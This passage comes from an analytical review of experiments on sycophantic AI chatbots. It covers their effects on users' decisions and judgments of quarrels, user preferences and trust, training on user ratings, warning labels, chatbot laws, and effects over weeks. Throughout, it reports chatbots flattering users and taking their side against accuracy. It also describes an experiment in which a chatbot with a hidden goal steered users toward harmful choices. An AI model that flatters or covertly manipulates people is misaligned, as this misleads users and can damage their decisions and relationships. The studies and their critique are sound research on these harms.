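Most of the tasks were also unfamiliar. Few people have a settled view on how many gallons of cola to produce when demand is uncertain, so a chatbot can easily bring up something they had not considered. Participants who got a comprehension question wrong converged by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the rest. The difference could be chance (p = 0.14), but it is consistent with the effect depending on how much people have left to learn. If people had thought about a subject for years, the useful part of the advice would add less, and the slant might matter more.

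The stakes were real but small, usually no more than a few dollars, and little in the tasks touched on people's opinion of themselves. A donation to charity comes somewhat closer to people's values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with money at stake after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They considered the AI more sycophantic and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This supports the finding that ordinary AI advice has modest effects on choices. It doesn't show whether more validation would change those choices, because the experiment did not vary how sycophantic the AI was. Donations could also have converged without changing the average, as in the dictator game example.

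Conlon and Schwardmann anticipate the objection that the decisions they tested are not the ones people worry about. They reply that social scientists have studied such decisions for decades, and that the experts they surveyed expected distortion in these very tasks. The survey is evidence against the claim that everybody knew in advance that sycophancy would be harmless here, but it can't show that the result holds elsewhere. The experts misjudged the effect on tasks like budgeting and tax estimates, perhaps because they underrated how informative the chatbot would be, but they could still be right about a family quarrel. They expected the most divergence in moral tasks, where the experiment's estimate is too imprecise to show whether they were right.

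The researchers also considered whether people might seek AI advice on the very tasks where it makes their choices diverge. Before each chat, participants said whether they would rather discuss the current task or a later one with the AI. With the baseline chatbot, choices converged by 0.20 standard deviations whether or not people had wanted to discuss that task. Participants were less keen to discuss moral tasks than other tasks, though people do ask chatbots moral questions outside experiments.

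Conlon and Schwardmann accept that validation may have stronger effects when a person's identity or ego is involved, and they cite the experiments on politics and personal conflicts as signs of this. The use of a disapproving chatbot for comparison explains part of the difference between their results and those of the conflict studies. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were also discussing their own conduct, and the researchers describe them as "genuine stakeholders".

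The two kinds of conversation also differ in what the chatbot can know. For a tax estimate, it can correct the user's arithmetic, whatever the user was leaning toward. In a quarrel between siblings, it has only the user's account of what the brother said or meant. In terms of the model, its honest estimate is then much less informative, so it does less to offset the slant. That could explain why ordinary AI advice moderates economic choices while validation in a quarrel leaves people surer that they were right. No experiment has yet varied how much the chatbot knows.

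## Do people trust and prefer an AI that validates them?

People give a validating AI better ratings than one that criticizes them, and about half choose it over a neutral or a challenging AI. But they don't seem to want more validation than ordinary chatbots already provide. When researchers made a default model more sycophantic, its ratings stayed about the same or fell slightly. The evidence on trust is more mixed, and very little of it shows how much people come to rely on a chatbot.

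### Liking a chatbot and relying on it

The experiments measure four outcomes. Participants may rate how good the replies were, how much they trust the chatbot, and how likely they are to use it again, or they may choose between several chatbots. These outcomes can differ, because a person may enjoy talking to a chatbot without trusting its advice.

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answers, or continuing to use it, when one could do otherwise. Ratings of quality and trust don't measure that, and people who say they want to return are only predicting their own behaviour. A choice between chatbots is a closer measure if it determines which one the person gets, but it shows only that they want another conversation, not that they will follow the advice. Cheng and colleagues put "promotes dependence" in the title of their paper, but they measured how likely people said they were to return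 with similar questions.

Trust ratings can also be a poor predictor of influence. In vignette study 2b, labeling the adviser as human raised people's moral trust (their belief in the adviser's integrity) by 1.09 points, while validation raised it by 0.68. Yet the human label did not affect how people judged the quarrel.

### Validation compared with criticism or neutrality

In live chats about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that validation raised people's ratings of the replies' quality by 0.46 points, trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.43, trust in its integrity by 0.45, and willingness to return by 0.61. Across their experiments, the gains were 9 to 15% for quality, 6 to 9% for trust and 13% for return. The published intervals imply a standardized effect (d) of about 0.3 for each gain in the live chats, half the size of the effect on how far people felt they were in the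 right.

The percentages also imply that willingness to return averaged roughly 4.7 after a disapproving chat and 5.3 after a validating one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so even people whose chatbot had called their conduct unjustified leaned slightly towards using it again.

As in the political experiments, these gaps may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for validation.

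Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a neutral option. In their fifth study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns each with a validating, a neutral and a challenging AI. The AIs appeared only as models A, B and C, in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the validating AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

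The published test statistic implies that the validating AI received 273 votes and the other two styles received 125 and 102. The validating AI beat the neutral one by more than two to one, so dislike of criticism alone can't explain the preference. But at least a fifth of participants preferred the challenging AI, and the 95% interval for the validating AI's share runs from about 50% to 59%, which only barely supports calling it a majority.

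People who chose the validating AI were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The results were similar in the team's single-chat study, where 391 people rated the validating AI well above the neutral one for recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73) and for understanding and care (d = 0.54), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

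Participants may also have chosen the neutral AI less often because removing the validating language made its replies stiff. Three turns give a chatbot little time to prove useful, but a person can tell almost at once whether it seems to understand them. The researchers also describe no further conversation after the choice, so participants apparently faced no consequences for choosing the most pleasant chatbot.

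### More validation than a default model gives

Three experiments included both a default model and a more validating one, and none clearly showed that people trusted the more validating model more or preferred it.

Braden Hall and William Hart published one experiment online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to a Korean-language account by Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating, a challenging or a default chatbot. People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and how much thought people put into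 their messages.

Lee gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how close "much the same" was. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and those who face objections have to write more just to answer them. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

After the policy discussions described earlier, Naveed and Fain had participants rate on 5-point scales how respectfully their chatbot had treated their view, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were. The average respect rating was 3.66 for the accuracy-first chatbot and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one.

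The table shows these ratings alongside results from two of the benchmark tests that Naveed and Fain ran on the chatbots. In one, a language model judged whether replies to personal questions and statements validated the user. In the other, each chatbot read 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side, and the researchers counted how often it cleared both parties. The last two columns show how much higher each chatbot's ratings were than the accuracy-first chatbot's, after statistical adjustment.

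| Chatbot | Replies that validated the user | Conflicts in which it cleared both sides | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 50% | 19% | – | – |
| Default model | 78% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All the gains in the last two columns are significant, but the default model did not differ significantly from either sycophantic chatbot. The strongly sycophantic chatbot was more than twice as likely as the default model to tell both sides of a quarrel that they had done nothing wrong, but participants did not respect it significantly more. With about 50 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The default model had the highest average trust rating (4.26), about half a point above the accuracy-first chatbot (3.73).

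Naveed and Fain call this pattern the "accuracy-approval gap", but the name overstates what the study can show. The accuracy results come from the test with a persistent simulated user, and the approval results come from the policy discussions. No participant chose between a true answer and a flattering one. On ordinary knowledge questions, without pressure from a user, all four chatbots were about equally accurate.

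The accuracy-first chatbot also differed in tone. It had instructions to push back directly and "skip unnecessary praise and filler", while the sycophantic chatbots had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. A respect rating seems especially likely to depend on tone.

Participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot lowest, but they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others (3.57 rounds per discussion, compared with 3.28 for the strongly sycophantic chatbot). People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions whichever chatbot they had, but those with the accuracy-first chatbot moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal than those with the default model. In the email-writing study, people who got feedback from the accuracy-first chatbot lengthened their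 drafts by 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were no better.

The third experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had far more data on this question, with about 10,000 conversations on mostly economic tasks. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on 5-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. One of these answers determined which chatbot a randomly selected 1% of participants got in a later conversation, so everyone had a small reason to answer honestly.

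The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower than the baseline for usefulness (p < 0.01) and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment (p < 0.05). People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of about 65% (p < 0.10, 95% interval from about −3.1 to +0.1 points). This small drop is weak evidence that people dislike extra sycophancy, but the interval does rule out any appreciable preference for it.

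When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one, which probably explains why it was less useful. Reassurance was a poor substitute because participants could earn a bonus for a correct answer in most of those tasks.

*Flattering to Deceive*, an older experiment on trust, found a similar result. Participants first had to use a language model and could then choose whether to keep using it, which comes closer to measuring reliance than a rating does. People who had seen sycophantic responses reported less trust than users of the standard ChatGPT, and their behaviour also showed less trust. Participants could check the model's answers. A chatbot may lose trust when it agrees with a claim people can look up, but not when it agrees with them about a family quarrel.

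### When agreement looks insincere

The more sycophantic chatbots in these experiments both agreed with people and flattered them. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied agreement and flattery separately. In that study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued for that opinion or kept giving both sides, using either a warm tone with praise or a neutral, professional style.

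Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a 7-point scale, for example whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". These are the averages:

| | Adopted the participant's view | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement went with lower authenticity when the chatbot also praised people, and with higher authenticity when it did not. The difference between these two effects is significant (p = 0.033):

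(3.55 − 4.03) − (4.09 − 3.71) = −0.86

Judging by the published standard errors, neither the 0.48-point drop with praise nor the 0.38-point rise without it is significant on its own at the 5% level. The evidence is stronger that praise changes how people react to agreement than that plain agreement makes a chatbot seem more sincere.

The abstract also reports that neutral chatbots that adapted their stance increased trust, but this result is indirect. Sun and Wang multiplied the estimated effect of the chatbot's style on authenticity by the estimated relationship between authenticity and trust. They did not assign authenticity at random, and people who already trust a chatbot may call it sincere for that reason. In the other direction, they found that praise made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with more trust. The net effect of flattery on trust therefore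 remains uncertain.

A little-noticed result in Cheng and colleagues' vignette study 2a supports the idea that warmth can spoil agreement. When the replies had a machine-like tone, validation raised moral trust by 0.61 points. In the tone of a close friend, the effect was 0.57 points smaller:

0.61 − 0.57 = 0.04

Participants placed almost no more moral trust in a warm reply that took their side than in a warm reply that criticized them. The interval around that difference barely excludes zero, and tone did not significantly affect the other ratings. Still, the result is in the same direction as the one on self-driving cars, and it comes from a separate sample that read about different topics.

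Participants may have found it unusually easy to notice that Sun and Wang's chatbot was siding with them, because it presented both sides, heard their view and then dropped one side, all within a few minutes. A chatbot that takes the user's side from its first reply shows no such change. In the live chats, participants often described the validating chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### Why the findings differ

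The results differ mostly because the comparison chatbots gave different amounts of validation. The validating AI did well against a disapproving AI, which gives none, and against the neutral AI in study 5, which gave less than an ordinary product does. It did no better, or slightly worse, than a default model. Approval seems to rise with validation up to about the level of today's chatbots and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount they like best.

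Subject matter explains the pattern less well. In Hall and Hart's study of relationship problems, too, the default chatbot was about as popular as the validating one, although one might expect people to want validation more about their love lives than about their taxes. Subject matter may explain the small loss in the economic tasks, where flattery took the place of information that people could use to earn money.

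The type of measure doesn't determine the direction of the result either. Cheng and colleagues found gains on all their ratings, while Conlon and Schwardmann found small losses on two ratings and on a choice with something at stake. What people are rating matters more, since validation clearly improves how well they feel understood but not how they rate the practical advice.

This account combines experiments with different topics, models and questions, so it is an untested inference. An experiment could test it by giving people with personal problems a neutral, a default and a more validating AI, then letting them choose one for a real second conversation. If approval levels off as validation increases, people should choose the default AI more often than the neutral one and about as often as the more validating one.

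### What this means for training on user ratings

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of which replies are better. According to Lee, researchers at Anthropic showed in 2023 that people more often preferred replies that matched the user's opinion and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on user satisfaction could therefore favor appeasing users over giving them constructive advice, and that developers have little reason to prevent this.

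If approval levels off as validation increases, user ratings would give developers a reason not to make a model less validating, but no reason to make it more so. By Naveed and Fain's figures, replacing the default model with their accuracy-first chatbot would lower satisfaction by about 0.6 points on a 5-point scale, while making the default model more sycophantic would not raise it.

Evidence from other models on the market is consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency showed no significant upward trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

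The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that training can still make a model more sycophantic than users want. According to Lee's summary of OpenAI's analysis, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. This probably made the model too sycophantic because users rate single replies, while participants in the experiments judged whole conversations. People can like a compliment in one reply and still dislike a conversation with twenty of them. Training also strengthens whatever earns slightly more approval, so a preference too small for an experiment to detect could still change a model over millions of ratings.

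Developers could ask users a narrower question, such as "Did this reply give you useful information or a new perspective?", instead of "Are you satisfied?" This should reward validation less, since people rated the neutral and the validating AI about equally on that kind of question. People also approve more of better models than of more flattering ones. In the economic tasks, participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the drop from extra sycophancy.

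A friendly tone may not require agreement. People rated the chatbot that praised them but still presented both sides of the argument about self-driving cars about as authentic (4.03) as the one that agreed without praise (4.09). The accuracy-first chatbot was blunt and tended to disagree, so its poor ratings don't show that users would reject a warm chatbot that told them the same things.

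## Do warnings and labels protect people from the effect?

So far, warnings that a chatbot may flatter its users have made people trust it slightly less but have not clearly changed the conclusions they reach. Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with people or steer them toward a hidden goal.

### Three banners above the same chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels on 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a validating AI. The chatbot's instructions, the eight turns and the questions about the quarrel came from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study. The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there throughout:

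- The control group saw no banner.
- The second group read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The fourth group read the same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any rating. Similarly, the human or AI label in Cheng and colleagues' vignette study 2b did not change how people judged the quarrel. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.18 for the shorter warning and −0.16 for the longer one), trust in its competence (−0.11 for both), perceived objectivity (−0.11 for both) and willingness to return (−0.15 and −0.11). In the earlier live chats, validation had raised trust and willingness to return by about 0.3 compared with disapproval, so the warnings cancelled roughly a third to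 a half of that gain.

The p-values published for the longer warning look too small. With about 650 people per group, an effect of d = 0.11 should have a p-value of about 0.05, but the published p-values for three of these effects are between 0.010 and 0.012. The shorter warning's figures don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

### When an interval supports a null result

Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues set a smallest effect of interest in advance, d = 0.15, to judge whether a result like this means that a label failed. If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below a benefit of 0.15, the data count against any benefit large enough to matter. If the interval contains both zero and 0.15, the experiment can't distinguish a useless label from a useful one.

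In the table, positive numbers mean that the label helped, either by lowering perceived rightness or by raising repair intention.

| Outcome | Banner | Estimated benefit (95% interval) | Result against the 0.15 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness | AI only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | On the line |
| Perceived rightness | Shorter warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | Inconclusive |
| Perceived rightness | Longer warning | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Inconclusive |
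| Repair intention | AI only | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | Supports a null |
| Repair intention | Shorter warning | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | Inconclusive |
| Repair intention | Longer warning | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | Supports a null |

Only two of the six results clearly support a finding of no effect. Three of the four results for the actual warnings are inconclusive, so the phrase "not its influence" in the paper's title is too strong. The abstract's claim that the warnings do not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence is more accurate.

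Part of the problem is that the test was hard to pass. The intervals extend about 0.11 on either side of each estimate, so a label could pass only if its estimated benefit was below about 0.04. Even a label with no effect would have passed only about 78% of the time.

The threshold was also rather high for repair intention. The validating and disapproving chatbots in the earlier live chats differed by about 0.26, so a label could have cancelled half of that difference and still counted as having no meaningful effect. The longer warning cancelled less than half, since its interval excludes benefits above 0.09. On perceived rightness, where the two chatbots differed by about 0.6, the same warning could have cancelled up to a third of the difference.

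### Why a warning might not help

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that validation works by making people feel understood, while a warning affects only what they think of the chatbot on reflection. Neither warning changed how understood, validated and cared for participants felt (d of 0.07 or less). They also cite earlier work in which flattery from other people influenced even those who recognized it as insincere. But nobody has shown that feeling understood is what makes people think they were right about a quarrel. In vignette study 2a, giving the replies the tone of a close friend did not significantly change either outcome, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

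Another possibility is that people think the warning applies to others. The banner described what the chatbot may do to users in general, and people often accept that a bias exists while doubting that it affects them. If so, a warning attached to a particular reply should work better than a general one.

Finally, a warning could give people false reassurance. Someone who has read that the chatbot flatters users may believe they have allowed for it, and then rely on its advice more. If this effect were strong, the warned groups should have felt more in the right than the control group. The estimates are slightly lower for the warned groups, so false reassurance may have weakened the warnings but probably didn't reverse their effect.

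The labels may also have had little influence to remove. Everyone in the experiment talked to a validating AI, so it can't show how people would have judged their quarrels without one. If the gap in the earlier live chats came mostly from the disapproving chatbot rather than the validating one, even a perfect warning about validation would hardly have changed people's ratings. A warning also doesn't tell users what the chatbot left out. The user who excluded a brother from a birthday dinner can discount every compliment and still not have heard the brother's side.

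### Warnings in political conversations

*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) tested warnings in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes. Their one-sentence summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the study ruled out a meaningful reduction or was inconclusive.

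Warnings do help people resist a chatbot that argues against their political views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that developers can prompt language models to persuade people and that such models may present information selectively.

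Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued for. The warnings reduced this movement by 48% (95% interval, 37% to 60%). People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

A warning can also make AI less effective at correcting people's mistakes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against them made it less able to persuade them that they were wrong.

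### Disclosures during a manipulative conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested much more detailed warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants asked for advice on an everyday topic from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Before and after the chat, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was on a scale from 0 to 100.

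Half of the participants got no warning. The other half saw a notice in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It said that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to highlight the relevant phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and its possible goal.

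Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a difference of 12 points (d = 0.50). The researchers describe this as a 78% reduction, but that percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference because some of the movement in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. The software had offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again.

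The disclosures did not affect confidence, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. Marvel and Ju's warnings did not reduce overconfidence either. Warnings may be better at stopping people from adopting a new belief than at stopping a conversation from making them surer of whatever they believe. However, the rise in confidence has the same weakness as the rise in belief, because the topics were also ones people had started out unsure about.

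### Timing, detail or direction?

The table compares the four experiments that tested a warning about slanted or manipulative replies.

| Experiment | What the chatbot did | When people saw the warning | How specific it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side in a quarrel | Throughout | General | No clear change in judgment |
| Marvel and Ju | Took the user's side in politics | – | – | No reduction in overconfidence |
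| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against the user's politics | Before the chat | General, or naming the direction | Attitude change cut by about half |
| Smith and colleagues | Steered the user toward a hidden goal | From the third reply | Reply by reply | Belief shift cut by 12 points |

Timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the chat began and were still less persuaded.

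It is harder to judge whether specific warnings protect people better than general ones. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which position the chatbot would argue for. This specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). But the published test doesn't rule out an advantage of about three points for the specific warning, which would nearly double the protection. Telling people which side a chatbot will take is also less specific than highlighting a manipulative phrase. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so their experiment can't show which of them helped.

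A third difference is whether the chatbot disagreed or agreed with people. Someone who wants to keep an opinion can use a warning as a reason to ignore a chatbot that argues against it. Heeding a warning about a flattering chatbot means doubting something they would like to believe. This explanation fits all four results, and Marvel and Ju's result suggests that politics is not what makes warnings work. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody has tested the same warning on a chatbot that agrees and one that disagrees.

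The banners may also have been too weak. Smith and colleagues' disclosures lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and its influence by 0.50. If influence always fell in that proportion, a banner that lowered trust by 0.18 would lower influence by about 0.11, close to the estimates of 0.08 and 0.09 for perceived rightness. Orchinik and Rand's warnings also had a small effect in absolute terms, about two points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand could detect it because they had asked for people's attitudes before the chat, which the label experiment did not do.

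A direct test would tag each reply from a validating AI, for example with "This reply takes your side and does not consider how your brother felt." One obstacle is that Smith and colleagues' tags relied on the chatbot's hidden plan, which a warning system wouldn't normally have. When they used a language model to detect manipulation from the text alone, its labels matched those of human annotators little more often than chance. Detecting one-sided advice may be easier, since GPT-4o's labels for which replies in Cheng and colleagues' live chats explained another person's perspective mostly matched those of two experts.

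### What California and New York require

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* on October 13, 2025. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, according to a California Legislature analysis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, SB 300, lists the notice rule as existing law.

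The required notice closely resembles the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human", which did not protect people from the effect of validation. The notice can still serve its purpose of stopping people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

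The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) regulates chatbots' replies and does not require warning labels, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as an example of proposed legislation on such labels. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law prohibits operators from providing 12 kinds of "unsafe" features to users under 18, including replies that engage in "flattery or sycophancy". Operators must check users' ages before offering these features to adults, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

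This law targets the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't depend on children noticing and acting on a warning. But its text doesn't specify what counts as flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told Levy that the law's broad terms leave unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, telling a teenager it was reasonable to feel hurt could be flattery or sound advice, depending on what happened.

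## Do the effects last or build up over weeks?

It is still unknown whether one validating chat affects people weeks later, because the experiments on single chats measured effects only on the same day. The best evidence on repeated use comes from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Compared with people who talked to a neutral AI, people who had 12 conversations with a validating one were slightly more inclined to turn to the chatbot for advice and slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. They did not spend less time with other people, rate themselves higher or become less humble. It is unclear from this experiment whether the two differences grew from one conversation to the next.

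### Persistence and accumulation

An effect persists if it is still there some time after the conversation that caused it, and accumulates if further conversations make it larger. To test persistence, researchers can randomly assign people to either one validating chat or one neutral chat and question them a few weeks later. To test accumulation, they have to vary the number of validating chats, or at least survey the groups repeatedly to see whether the gap between them widens. A single survey on the day of the last chat can't distinguish persistence from accumulation, because people may only be reacting to that chat.

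The two are connected. Suppose each validating chat raises somebody's perceived rightness by an amount e, and a fraction r of the total effect so far is left when the next chat begins. After n chats, the effect is:

e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose e is 0.1 points and there are 12 chats. If none of the effect lasts from one chat to the next (r = 0), the effect at the end is still 0.1. If half lasts, the effect levels off at 0.2 after a few chats. If 90% lasts, it reaches 0.72 and is still growing. An effect that fades quickly can't build up much, however often people chat. The formula assumes that the twelfth compliment works as well as the first, but people may get used to compliments.

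The results on quarrels, political opinions, number rules and economic choices come from questions people answered in the same session as the chat. The half-point drop in repair intention that Cheng and colleagues found in their live chats, for example, may have disappeared within days.

Even a short-lived effect can have lasting consequences if people act on it. If the user who left a brother out of the birthday dinner sends him an angry message that evening, the message could harm their relationship even if the user feels less sure of being in the right by Sunday.

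### One chat, with questions weeks later

Two large British trials questioned people weeks after a single chat with an AI. Neither varied how much the AI validated people, but both show why same-day results are a poor guide to later ones.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered further questions. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

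Following advice on a hobby may only mean trying a new recipe, but even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice they received. Some may have said yes because it seemed the expected answer. Still, one conversation can apparently lead people to act in the following weeks, which the experiments on apologies could not show.

The effect on well-being did not last. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined well-being measure than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

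Luettgau and colleagues also used a language model to score how sycophantic each conversation was. They found no relationship between the overall score and whether people followed the advice. When they split the score into parts, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to have followed its advice. This is only weak evidence that validation makes advice more influential, because the analysis was exploratory and people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to follow advice.

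*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the second trial, varied how much a chatbot tried to form a personal bond with the user. In one part, 1,506 people had a single chat and answered final questions a month later. By then, whether their chatbot had sought a bond made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship in future. The researchers asked about this only at the start and end of the month, so an effect might have faded in between or never existed.

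### Expecting friends to be harder work

Ibrahim and colleagues ran three shorter studies before their three-week experiment. They wanted to know whether a validating AI gives people something they usually get from friends, and whether this changes what they expect of their friends.

In study 1, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about it with either somebody close to them or a chatbot. They associated emotional support (care and understanding) and esteem support (recognition of their strengths) mainly with close friends and family. In study 2, the validating AI provided more of both than a neutral AI did.

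In Study 3, 592 participants named the person they would normally go to about their situation, discussed the situation with a validating or a neutral AI, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had talked to the validating AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02 to 0.34, so the effect is small and might be close to zero.

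Participants did not go on to have the conversation with the friend. People often misjudge how a talk will go, and one they dread may turn out to take little effort. The expectation matters mainly if it stops them from starting the conversation, and only a longer study could show whether it does.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Study 4 included 1,364 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a validating AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with a chatbot talked to it four times a week for three weeks. Each time, they picked one of 16 topics, such as ending a friendship, and exchanged at least seven turns. All the topics involved questionable decisions, where approval could do the most damage.

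The table compares the validating AI with the neutral one. Intellectual humility is people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

| Outcome | Validating AI compared with neutral AI | Preregistered as a primary outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between seeking advice from close others and from the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19) | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | Yes |
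| Self-rating compared with others | No significant difference | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | No, exploratory |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | No |
| Certainty | No significant difference | No |
| Emotional well-being | No significant difference | No |

The first result is the best supported, because the researchers had predicted it and corrected for the number of comparisons. The effect is modest. At d = 0.19, about 58% of the validated group would lean more toward the chatbot than the neutral group's average. The measure compares the chatbot with friends, so it doesn't show whether people felt more drawn to the chatbot or less drawn to their friends.

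Ibrahim and colleagues write that users became nearly as likely to seek advice from the validating AI as from friends and family. That change over time is hard to establish because participants first answered about "an AI chatbot" in general, then answered the weekly surveys about their own chatbot. Someone may distrust chatbots in general but like the one they have been using, so the first answer isn't a proper baseline for the later ones. The comparison between the validating and neutral groups doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions.

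The lower social satisfaction is more worrying if it is real, but the evidence for it is weaker. The gap is about a fifth of a point, and social satisfaction was one of several exploratory measures. Both groups were fairly satisfied.

A validating AI could produce such a gap in at least two ways. It could change how people judge their friends, who may look worse beside a chatbot that always understands, even if they behave as they always have. It could also change how people treat their friends, because its advice was less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and people who act on it may provoke real quarrels. Asking the friends would help to tell these explanations apart.

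The null results matter as much, because 12 approving conversations about questionable decisions should have revealed whether validation quickly makes people arrogant or isolated. The null result on self-ratings is the most informative because it rules out even a conventionally small effect. The others may be less precise. A simple comparison of two groups of about 340 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.21, so the study could have missed an effect on time spent with others as large as the one it found on advice-seeking.

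Participants who seemed more vulnerable, because they had weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice, did not respond significantly more strongly on the primary outcomes. Detecting such differences takes far more people than detecting an average effect, so this result is limited reassurance about lonely users.

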